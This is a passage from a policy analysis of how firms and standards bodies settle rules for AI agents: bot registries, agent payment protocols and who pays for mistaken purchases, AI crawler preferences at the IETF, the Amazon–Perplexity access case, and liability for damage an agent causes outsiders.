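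Cloudflare's position is easier to explain, because it sells protection to websites. In November 2026 it argued that websites bear the burden of nearly all of 14 problems that AI agents cause (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Rijo also describes a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent and so could spare the agent's other users from being blocked. Depending on how the operator generates the ID, it might also let a website recognise the same person on each visit. The IETF group's charter excludes authentication of users, so companies may settle this question without the group. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members, so it is impossible to check whether they include small bot operators.

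### The contest over registries

A signature lets a website recognise a bot that has visited before, but gives no information about a new one. A separate proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), describes a file in which an operator states its bot's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Cloudflare and Amazon's agent service had already published a format for registries of such bots in October 2025. Anyone may compile a registry, but whoever keeps one that most websites rely on can decide which bots those sites admit.

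Several companies have a stake in which standards are adopted. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, said when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation that agents need "a verifiable identity tied to a real organization." A rule that ties identity to domain names would bring it business. VeriSign, which runs the registry for .com, joined at the same time. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation took on the Agent Name Service, another system for identifying and finding agents.

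Agreement has been slower here than on signatures. The working group's April 2026 deadline also covered a specification for conveying information about bots, but when the group adopted the signature draft in September, Meunier and Major still cited the registry proposal as separate work in progress. The group may have wanted to finish the signatures first, so it is too early to attribute the delay to a struggle for control.

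The registry question is still open, so it can be scored before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a bot must appear in a recognised registry before websites treat it as verified. An operator with no website has almost no chance of benefiting from this rule, so the roles are fixed, and role reversibility predicts that the two sides will not agree by October 2027, two years after Cloudflare published its format. If firms instead mainly want a common system, as they did with MCP, they should have settled on one registry by then, and small operators should have joined it without sustained objection.

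## Payments made by agents and who bears the loss

A woman tells a shopping agent to buy one desk lamp for under $100. The agent buys two at $90 each and charges her card $180. Each lamp is within the price limit, and the shop sends what the agent ordered. She doesn't want to pay for the second lamp, so someone else may have to bear the loss.

Six parties have a stake in the purchase. The woman is the consumer and the agent's principal, and the shop is the merchant. The agent provider is the company that runs the agent. The issuer is the bank that gave the woman her card, and the acquirer is the bank that handles card payments for the shop. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets the rules between them. If the woman successfully disputes the charge, the result is a chargeback, in which the issuer refunds her and recovers the money from the acquirer, which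 takes it from the shop.

Card rules were not designed for a buyer that is neither the cardholder nor the merchant. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, explains that card networks distinguish payments a cardholder makes in person or online from payments a merchant collects later with permission the cardholder gave earlier. An agent that chooses the merchant itself fits neither category. It may also fail fraud checks, because it runs in a data centre and cannot receive a passcode by text message.

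### Recording what the user authorised

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the agent turn the woman's request into constraints, such as a maximum total. She approves them on a screen that does not rely on a language model. Once the agent has chosen a lamp, the shop sends a signed description of the basket, and the agent presents it along with the approved constraints. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop must check the basket against every applicable constraint. If the constraints allow one lamp and at most $100 in total, the $180 order fails. The agent may not reuse an approval for another basket unless the first was rejected, which should prevent it from buying one lamp twice.

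The first step is the weak point because the agent writes the constraints. If it writes "lamps under $100 each" and the woman approves this without noticing the plural, every check succeeds and the record shows that she authorised both lamps. Other mistakes are hard to rule out in advance. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), also from a law firm, gives the example of an agent booking a flight that meets all of a traveller's stated requirements but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags.

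The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, relies on a payment token. FBT Gibbons describes Stripe's version as limited to one merchant and one basket total, with the card details kept away from the AI model. A thief could do little with a stolen token. But if the agent puts two lamps in the basket by mistake, a token for the $180 total will pay for both.

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol attaches three signed pieces of information to a purchase, covering the network's approval of the agent, the customer's identity and the payment details. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes checking each purchase against the consumer's limits, such as spending no more than $100 on shoes. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a record of what the consumer authorised. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces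 Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, the record also gives a merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

| Scheme | Main backers | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Google, with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its launch supporters | Records constraints and the final basket |
| ACP | OpenAI, Stripe and Meta | Connects agents to checkouts and limits the payment token |
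| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Identifies the agent and customer to the merchant |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google | Records what the consumer authorised |

### Several formats instead of one

More than 60 firms supported AP2 when Google announced it in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026, Google gave AP2 and Mastercard gave Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops passkeys and other login standards. People from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on the two specifications, and OpenAI co-chairs a related group on authentication (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

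Eco's *Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which launched with ACP, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. The protocol continued, and xpay's *ACP* lists OpenAI, Stripe and Meta as its maintainers.

Companies are mostly connecting the schemes instead of choosing one. A Visa service announced in April accepts payments through Visa's own protocol, ACP and two others. Adyen, a payment processor, supports both ACP's payment specification and Google's rival system for shopping. In August, Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other firms formed a group to standardise authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make agent protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard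 work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

EMVCo, the technical body that six card networks own, published a further proposal in September. The draft, which imposes no requirements, would let banks, merchants and others consult a shared record of a consumer's instructions before and after a payment. This could help with a monthly budget, for instance, where one order may be acceptable alone but not after three others. EMVCo warns that the number of existing standards could fragment the market.

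PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. That is slower and looser agreement than rivals reached on MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. One likely reason is that a payment processor can support several formats for its merchants, so each merchant loses less from the lack of a common one.

### Who pays for the second lamp

US law gives the woman different rights depending on her card. For debit cards, Regulation E limits her loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it, and to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days. The bank must prove that she authorised the payment. But these limits may not apply if she gave someone access to her card or account and they made a payment she hadn't allowed. Goodwin considers it largely settled that she is responsible in that case,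 whether she gave access to a person or an AI agent. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a banking trade group, treats the question as open.

If she reports the second lamp within two days, this decides whether she loses $90 or at most $50. After that the limit is $500, so she could lose the full $90 either way. Telling the bank that the agent no longer has her permission protects her against its later purchases, but not this one.

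Regulation Z covers credit cards and limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. That limit does not apply if whoever made the purchase had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions. Paying by credit card also lets the woman dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, so she could refuse the second lamp and dispute the $90. Goodwin expects the merchant to bear such losses in practice, and merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their card service. If the lamp comes back undamaged, though, the shop loses only postage and handling costs.

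The major card networks go further than the law by voluntarily promising that cardholders will not pay for unauthorised transactions. Visa added provisions on agents to its rulebook in April 2026, while Mastercard's public rules do not mention agents. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, quotes a Visa clause that makes the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction." Yet Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), another vendor's publication, reports that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability promise for purchases by agents. The two statements are compatible if the promise covers a hijacked agent and the clause covers an agent that misreads its instructions. Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide has a category for purchases by an agent that misreads its instructions.

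The agent provider has duties to the network but few clear ones to the woman. Visa requires it to register, verify her instructions, apply limits that match them and keep records. Compliance probably protects the provider from network penalties, but she can still claim that it broke its contract or exceeded her authority. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. She is unlikely to go to court over $90. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium were sceptical that many consumers would bring small claims, given legal costs and arbitration clauses. UETA's right to cancel a mistaken order may not help her either, because the agent made the mistake.

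A user could have even fewer rights if the agent avoids cards. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a protocol that settles payments in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. It has no chargebacks. The Consumer Bankers Association fears that agents seeking lower costs will send payments through such systems without users understanding which protections they have given up.

### Two questions with the same agreement rating

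Rules on the format of proof are separate from rules on who bears the loss. An accurate record helps whichever side is right, whether the agent ignored a shopper's clear limit or the shopper approved a purchase and later regretted it. A shop that only sells may therefore gain from a common format in many of its disputes. Some firms also act on more than one side. PayPal serves both shoppers and merchants, and AP2 allows one company to perform several or all of its five roles.

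A rule that makes consumers pay for an agent's mistakes can never benefit a consumer in a dispute with a shop. The figures below are rough estimates, because nobody has published a count of who wins disputes over agents' purchases.

| Rule question | Lowest chance of benefiting | Roles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should firms use a common format to prove what a user authorised? | 0.3 to 0.5 | Reversible or mixed | Partly agreed |
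| Must a consumer pay when her agent exceeds its instructions? | Near 0 for a consumer | Fixed | Partly agreed |
| Does a cardholder escape liability when a thief uses her card? | Near 0 for an issuer | Fixed | Agreed |

The first two ratings are the same, so they do not support the prediction. Both are provisional because the two-year period for AP2 ends in September 2027 and the one for Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility ends in April 2028. The second rating also assumes that no known lawsuit or formal objection means Visa's rule is accepted, but few consumers have had a reason to object yet. Visa (2026) announced its first live agent purchases at independent European merchants only in July, and TinyFish counted four participating merchants.

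The parties' work on the two questions gives the prediction some support. Competitors have contributed their formats to shared technical bodies, but none of those bodies has proposed a common rule on who pays. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* reports that an earlier AP2 specification included an illustrative table of who might be liable, with separate entries for wrong purchases the user had approved and those she had not. Version 0.2 explains how to verify the records but leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The drafters of UETA and the UN model law also avoided questions that divided parties with fixed roles. However, a technical body has little authority to allocate losses, so it might have left the subject out even if everyone agreed.

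### Banks on both sides of a card payment

Older card rules seem at first to be a better test. A bank that issues cards and also serves merchants will sometimes want a chargeback to succeed and sometimes want it to fail. If 60% of its disputes involve its cardholders and 40% its merchants, it has a 0.6 chance of benefiting from a rule that favours issuers. Such banks should be able to agree on common dispute rules, and the card networks have long had common rules. The Consumer Bankers Association traces Mastercard's to 1966. It quotes David Stearns, a historian of Visa, who describes the early operating rules as a structure in which "the competing members can cooperate."

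But nobody can rate the banks' roles without knowing how many both issued cards and signed up merchants, and in what proportions. American Express does both itself, while many small banks only issue cards. A bank with no merchants always benefits from a rule that favours issuers, so its role is as fixed as the woman's.

Even a full count might not settle the matter, because acquirers usually pass chargebacks on to merchants. Two banks can easily accept a rule if a merchant will reimburse whichever of them bears the loss. Stearns notes that the operating rules also set terms that acquirers had to enforce in their contracts with merchants. Agreement among the banks may therefore show only that they could pass the loss to someone else, much as medieval guild members could agree on high prices at their customers' expense.

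The acquirer also pays the issuer an interchange fee on each purchase and normally recovers it from the merchant. If a bank issues cards used for $5 billion of purchases and also handles $5 billion of merchants' sales, then at a fee of 2% it receives $100 million and pays $100 million. It recovers most of what it pays from its merchants, who pay fees but don't receive them. American merchants have been suing over these fees since at least 2005. This fits the prediction, although a dispute over so much money might last for decades regardless of the parties' roles.

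The networks' zero-liability promise is harder to reconcile with the prediction. Cardholders never become issuers, yet the networks gave them more protection than Congress required. The promise makes people more willing to use cards, and the Consumer Bankers Association says interchange fees help pay for it. So parties with fixed roles can agree on who bears a loss when both gain from extra business and a third party covers much of the cost.

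### The dispute over agents' mistakes so far

Something similar could happen with agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments. Providers might win over some reluctant consumers by refunding purchases that go beyond the customer's instructions. If most large providers did this without being legally required to, and merchants accepted the terms, the second question would become another exception to the prediction. But the survey doesn't show that people hesitate because of liability. They may expect agents to choose badly.

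For now, firms that have taken a public position tend to defend their own side. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says the company, which processes payments for merchants, is lobbying for rules that put no undue burden on any single party. It considers liability for fraud reasonably well settled when an agent has authenticated properly. Goodwin expects large merchants to use contracts to shift the risk of authorisation disputes to agent providers, while small merchants mostly lack the leverage to do so. Bargaining power may therefore determine who pays among businesses whose roles are equally fixed.

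Consumer groups' views are harder to establish. The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the bankers' symposium, but its rules kept remarks anonymous, and the resulting white paper disclaims any consensus.

Regulators have begun to take an interest. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). This is nearly the opposite of Visa's clause. Agent platforms are likely to face scrutiny over how they divide liability with their customers, according to an analysis published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York.

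## Access to websites by AI crawlers and shopping agents

A shopping agent can buy a desk lamp only if it can access the shop's website. The shop may want to block it, for instance because an agent doesn't look at advertisements, while the shopper may think she should be free to use whatever software she likes. Publishers have a similar dispute with AI companies over crawlers, programs that automatically visit websites and copy their pages. AI companies use the copies to train models and answer people's questions.

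### robots.txt and the bargain behind it

Site owners have had a way to ask crawlers to stay away since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. The owner lists in it the parts of the site that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should avoid. A well-behaved crawler reads the file before it fetches anything else, but nothing forces it to comply. *AIPREF Update*, a blog post by an editor of a proposed addition to the system, calls the file "little more than a polite request".

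The roles here are fixed, since a newspaper publishes and a search engine crawls. Yet the main search companies respected robots.txt for decades, because both sides gained. The search engine copied the newspaper's pages and sent readers back, and the newspaper could show those readers advertisements. Search engines also lost little by skipping a few pages, and sites could block a crawler that ignored the file.

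AI answers weakened this bargain. If a chatbot answers a question using the newspaper's reporting, the reader may never visit the newspaper, which still pays to serve its pages to the crawler. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Summaries tend to appear for particular kinds of question, so they may not account for the whole gap.

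According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages in July 2025 for every visitor that Anthropic's products sent to a website, compared with about 1,100 for OpenAI and about five for Google. These ratios are probably too high, because visits from mobile apps often carry no record of where they came from. TollBit, a company that sells AI developers access to websites, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. Both Cloudflare and TollBit earn money from sites that want to control crawlers.

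Publishers and crawler operators had the same fixed roles when they got along as when they later came into conflict, so role reversibility can't explain the change. The difference was in how much publishers got in return for their pages.

### A vocabulary that almost succeeded

robots.txt also has a practical weakness, which is that it identifies crawlers by name. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training has to know every company's crawlers and what each is for. In January 2025 the IETF, which is also working on signed identities for bots, set up the AI Preferences working group to let publishers state what others may do with their pages.

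*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, in its current draft (Keller and Thomson, 2026), would let a site publish the line "train-ai=n, search=y", meaning that AI developers should not train on its pages but search engines may list them. A company could then crawl the site once for several purposes and use each page only as the site allows. It could also ignore the line, and the publisher would be unlikely to find out. Breaches of robots.txt are easier to catch, because the site's records show which pages a crawler requested.

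The group's first deadline was the end of August 2025, according to the IETF's *Group history*, and in June its chairs reported that the work was nearly complete. In September they issued a last call, a final invitation to object before a draft moves forward. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), written by the chairs, reports that several participants then challenged the whole approach. They pointed out that AI is a technique. Asking publishers whether AI may process their articles is a bit like asking whether Python programs may. Publishers care much more about the purpose, such as training a chatbot or showing readers a summary that replaces the article.

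The group started again in Zürich in early October, with categories based on purposes and a new deadline of August 2026, which it missed. The table shows which uses a publisher could accept or refuse in successive versions.

| Version | AI training | Search | AI answers | All automated uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | All AI models, with a separate term for generative ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
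| September 2025 | Same as July | Yes | No | Yes |
| October 2025 | Foundation models | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| August 2026 | Generative models | Yes | No | No |
| September 2026 | Generative models | Yes | Yes | No |

Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The latest version, from September 2026, still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus "either in whole or part". The group met online in October and scheduled sessions for the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. According to the IETF mailing list, the chairs were also asking members about another meeting in February 2027, which would be more than two years after the group began.

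### Which definitions divided publishers from AI companies

Training caused the least disagreement between the two sides. In August 2025 the chairs believed the group had consensus on the training terms, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025). Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, is one of the draft's editors. Later arguments were mostly about what the training category should cover, for instance whether a publisher's refusal should apply to training a spam filter. At a meeting in April 2026, a poll showed a strong preference for a broad definition covering all AI models, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). But by August the Keller and Thomson draft covered only models that generate content. Under either definition, publishers could refuse to let their work be used to train a chatbot.

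AI developers may have found a training term easier to accept because one site's refusal makes little difference to them. *AIPREF Update* notes that there is far too much other material for refusals to have prevented the development of AI. A refusal can matter more when a user asks an AI about yesterday's council meeting, because only one local newspaper may have covered it.

Both sides wanted a term for search, since most publishers want to appear in results, but each objected to the first definition. Needham (2025), of the BBC, argued on the mailing list that a search engine could add links to an AI-written answer and call it search. Publishers can't realistically leave search, so they would have to accept the AI answers too. Search companies worried that sites would allow search but refuse all training, which would keep search engines from working well. According to Open Future's *Evolution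 of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025), a search engine's representative confirmed that even traditional search depends heavily on training AI models on the pages it indexes. The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) records a participant telling the group in March 2026 that search without AI no longer existed and that only the results page differed.

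The newer definition gives each side part of what it wanted. If a site allows search, the search engine may train models on its pages, but only for use in search. Summaries don't count as search. This is a sensible compromise between parties with fixed roles, although the group has not formally accepted it.

The worst disagreement was over the many AI products that look up web pages when someone asks a question and pass the text to a model, which writes a reply. Publishers wanted a term that would let them refuse this use. Their opponents replied that the proposed term was so broad it would give websites control over almost anything people did with AI, including making pages accessible to disabled readers. Open Future described the two positions as "irreconcilable". On 8 August 2025 the chairs removed the term, saying they could not see "a path to consensus in the foreseeable future."

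Removing the disputed term did not produce agreement either. Needham objected in September that without it the vocabulary "does not meet publisher needs". Publishers already had robots.txt and had joined the talks largely to gain some control over AI answers. Leaving out divisive questions had worked better for the drafters of UETA, the US model law on electronic transactions.

At the April 2026 meeting, two participants cited data on small publishers' loss of visitors from search and complained of "Frankenstein recipes" that AI systems stitched together from several sources. Another participant thought that controlling what people do with published information went against the basic bargain of publishing on the open web. The people who wrote down the objections were arguing over revenue as well as principle, and neither side seems likely to need the other's rule.

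People divided differently over a term for refusing every automated use. The IETF's *Vocabulary Status Update* summarises the argument for it, which is that it would cover unexpected uses, as generative AI was when most of today's web pages were published. The argument against it was that it could have unintended consequences. Needham wanted the term narrowed or removed, although he works for a publisher. *AIPREF Update* suggests that this conflict may be one for legislatures or regulators to resolve.

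### What else held the group back

Some participants feared that a request would become a legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to follow robots.txt and certain later versions of it. In November 2025, Simon (2025), a lawyer at Google, wrote to the mailing list that EU law therefore already required compliance. Keller replied that the code is voluntary and that only 27 organisations had signed it. Simon answered that the European Commission sees the code as explaining duties that already exist. People bargain harder over a rule when they don't know how binding it will be, whatever their roles.

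The group also had to consider people who neither publish for a living nor build AI. Badii (2025), in *AI Preferences Signaling*, set out to document how the signals could affect end users other than publishers. At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, a small site operator said that somebody else expresses preferences on her behalf and she doesn't know what they choose. According to the IETF minutes, one of the chairs also asked how many people ever change a default setting. If few do, the web hosting companies that choose the defaults will be setting preferences for millions of site owners.

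Delays are normal at the IETF, and the group had to define terms such as "AI" that have no agreed meaning. These factors explain some of the slow progress on training, where the two sides were not far apart. They are less able to explain why AI answers were repeatedly removed and restored. In the March 2026 minutes, Nate Hake, a travel blogger, called this "the central issue", and Needham agreed.

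### Who enters the store

Shopping agents raise a different form of the problem because they usually visit a website for a particular person. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant. Suppose a woman logs in to her Amazon account in Comet and asks the assistant to find a lamp. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

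Amazon told Perplexity to stop and, in November 2025, sued it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both laws concern unauthorised access to computers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

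On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case is decided, against Perplexity. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. Chesney followed an earlier case in which Power Ventures had kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held that the users' permission was not enough. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), stays during the appeal kept Chesney's order from ever taking effect.

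The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision on 4 August. The court had to decide who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant searches for a product. The judges reasoned that the hacking law concerns access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the California claim failed for the same reasons. This reasoning is close to how UETA treats contracts made by software.

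Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, had also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. On 10 September the court denied another Amazon request to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

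The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws and sent the case back to the lower court, so the case is not over. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls the issue a question of first impression, meaning that no appeals court had ruled on it, and stresses that the court decided it on the facts presented. One of those facts was that the screen information passed through the customer's own device. A court could reach a different result for an agent that runs in its provider's data centre and logs in to Amazon from there.

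The Ninth Circuit lifted a ban on Perplexity but did not order Amazon to give Comet access, so Amazon can presumably still try to block it technically or enforce its terms of use against customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the decision as potentially offering AI developers "a measure of protection".

The IETF group faces the same question. Its September 2026 draft lets a publisher refuse the use of a page as input to a generative model, unless the user provides the page directly. The draft leaves open whether pasting in a link counts as providing the page. If it does, a publisher's refusal would not apply to an agent that opens an article because its user supplied the address. In October Hake asked on the mailing list why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage". The Ninth Circuit had just treated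 much the same conduct as the customer's own.

### Amazon's own buying agent

Amazon also sends an agent, Buy for Me, to other companies' websites. It announced the service in April 2025. When Amazon doesn't stock an item, a customer can find it in Amazon's app and have the agent buy it on the brand's own website, using the customer's name, address and card details. CNBC reported in January 2026 that the service had grown from about 65,000 products to more than 500,000, and that some independent shop owners were angry to find their goods listed without their permission.

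If role reversibility matters, a company on both sides, like Amazon, should have welcomed Comet, or at least reached terms with Perplexity.

Roles are reversible only if each party could end up in the other's position. Perplexity has no large store for other companies' agents to visit, so it has almost no chance of benefiting from a rule that lets stores exclude agents. Amazon's and Perplexity's roles therefore count as fixed, however many agents Amazon runs.

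Amazon's two roles are also far from equal. A rule that shops must admit any customer's agent would help Amazon when its agent buys elsewhere and hurt it when another company's agent buys from Amazon. If the gain and loss per purchase were equal, Amazon would favour the rule only if its agent made more purchases at other shops than other agents made at Amazon. Nobody has published those numbers, but Amazon is the largest online store in the United States, and Buy for Me covers only goods that Amazon doesn't sell.

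The imbalance could be worse if a company has more money at stake in one role than in the other. Suppose Amazon loses $3 in advertising revenue whenever another company's agent shops on its site, and earns $1 whenever its own agent shops elsewhere. Amazon would come out ahead only if its agent made more than three purchases elsewhere for each purchase an outside agent made on Amazon. These amounts are invented, and outside agents may also bring Amazon sales it would otherwise have missed. Still, a company can hold both roles and have good reason to argue for rules that favor only one.

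A more charitable reading is that Amazon accepts a shop's right to refuse an agent both when it is the shop and when it operates the agent, which is the consistency that role reversibility predicts. When it sued, Amazon said that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. It also lets brands withdraw from Buy for Me by contacting it. But the rule suits Amazon better than it suits a small shop. Amazon has staff who watch for unwanted agents and lawyers who write to the agents' makers, whereas a stationery shop may not know it is in Buy for Me until an odd order arrives.

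### Scoring access

The chances of benefiting given below are not based on published counts, but in each case one party changes sides so rarely that a count would probably make no difference.

| Rule question | Lowest chance of benefiting | Roles | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should search crawlers stay off pages that a site asks them to avoid? | Near 0 for a search engine | Fixed | Agreed |
| Should publishers have a standard way to refuse AI training? | Near 0 for an AI developer | Fixed | Partly agreed |
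| Should publishers have a standard way to refuse use in AI answers? | Near 0 for an AI developer | Fixed | Not agreed |
| May a store shut out a customer's shopping agent? | Near 0 for an agent provider without a store | Fixed | Not agreed |

The last two rows fit the prediction and the top row contradicts it. No row involves reversible roles, so the table can't show whether reversible roles would have helped. The range of outcomes is more informative, with agreement easiest where the crawler's owner lost little by obeying a refusal and hardest where the owner could lose the product itself, such as an answer based on the only available report or a purchase at the largest store.

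Some of these ratings are debatable. A reader might rate training as "not agreed", since the draft still disclaims consensus on everything in it. The rating for AI answers is based on the chairs' judgement in August 2025, taken as evidence that one side had refused, and it could improve if the term now in the draft stays there. The last rating is based on a single lawsuit between two companies, and other stores may be willing to admit agents.

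### Blocking, paid crawling and licences

While the IETF group argued, companies made private arrangements. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. The default helps owners who would never have edited a robots.txt file, but it also adds to Cloudflare's power as a gatekeeper.

Cloudflare began a trial of paid crawling on the same day. A site owner sets a price per request. When an AI company's crawler asks for a page, it receives the price instead of the page, and the company can pay or go without. Cloudflare handles the billing. The system depends on signed bot identities, because otherwise one company could run up charges in another's name.

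Large publishers can do better by negotiating licences. The New York Times agreed in 2025 to let Amazon use its articles and recipes for $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Wall Street Journal. The IETF draft would leave such deals in place, since a contract that permits a use will probably override a published refusal. A large publisher could therefore refuse everyone by default and sell exceptions. Small publishers rarely have an archive that an AI company would negotiate to license.

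Companies have also published their own machine-readable signals without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare's has three categories that broadly match those from Zürich, and the April 2026 minutes mention two private schemes with a category for AI answers. But a publisher can send a signal that no one has agreed to follow. EDRLab, which develops technology for digital reading, complains that the dominant search engines bundle search results with AI answers and say that a site refusing one will drop out of the other. The IETF (2026) minutes from March record a related fear that sites opting out of AI training would disappear from search results. Some participants called this an imbalance of power.

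Blocking and paid crawling have limited effect because a publisher could lose many of its readers by turning away Google's crawler, though it loses little by turning away a start-up's. Smaller AI companies may end up paying for pages that Google gets free.

A licence also does not show that the two sides agree on the rule behind it, just as Netflix's contract with Comcast did not. The publisher and the buyer may still disagree about whether AI companies ever needed permission.

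Small sites would probably earn little from charging AI crawlers. If a travel blog with 300 pages charged one cent a page, and ten AI companies each crawled the whole site every month, the blog would earn $30 a month.

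## Injury to outsiders and the management of workers

A publisher that objects to an AI crawler can block it or try to charge for access, but someone whose home or reputation an agent damages may not have known that the agent existed. Workers have a contract with their employer, but most cannot negotiate over the software that rates them. Outsiders and workers nearly always bear the risk in these situations, and because the roles rarely reverse, role reversibility predicts conflict over the rules.

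### Who pays for a flooded flat

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage the heating in an apartment building. During a cold week the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins €20,000 worth of furniture in the flat below. The woman who owns that flat has never dealt with the company.

Under negligence, an outsider harmed by a company's AI agent recovers her loss if she proves that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Under product liability, the agent's developer pays if a defect in the agent caused the damage, and European law does not require her to prove that the developer was careless.

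If the company had tested the agent thoroughly and fitted a frost alarm, it was probably not negligent, and she would bear the whole €20,000. Strict liability would make the company pay all of it. Product liability would make the developer pay if she could show that the agent was defective, perhaps because it ignored frost warnings.

Even when the company was careless, proving it is expensive. Suppose the owner has an even chance of winning €20,000, but must pay an expert €8,000, which she cannot recover, to find out why the agent turned off the heating. Suing is then worth €2,000 to her on average, before legal fees, and she may well give up. A rule that raised her chance of winning to 70% would make the claim worth €6,000 and increase the company's expected payment by €4,000.

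Rules about proof therefore mostly move money from one side to the other, though they also give companies more reason to install alarms. In Fon and Parisi's rescue model, parties accept a transfer only if they are about equally likely to be on either side, and here the odds are far from even.

### The directive that failed

The European Commission proposed such a rule about proof, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's milder proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and helped claimants prove causation.

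The owner of the flooded flat would still have had to prove that the company breached a duty meant to prevent such damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the agent did, and that the agent's action caused the flood. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the action, unless the company showed otherwise. This agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, and for such systems the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link between breach and action excessively difficult to prove.

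Industry groups opposed even the AI Liability Directive. In November 2024, DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) called it "simply not needed" because the EU had just extended its product liability rules to software. Two months later, twelve trade associations made the same argument in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025) and asked governments to try the new product rules before adding others.

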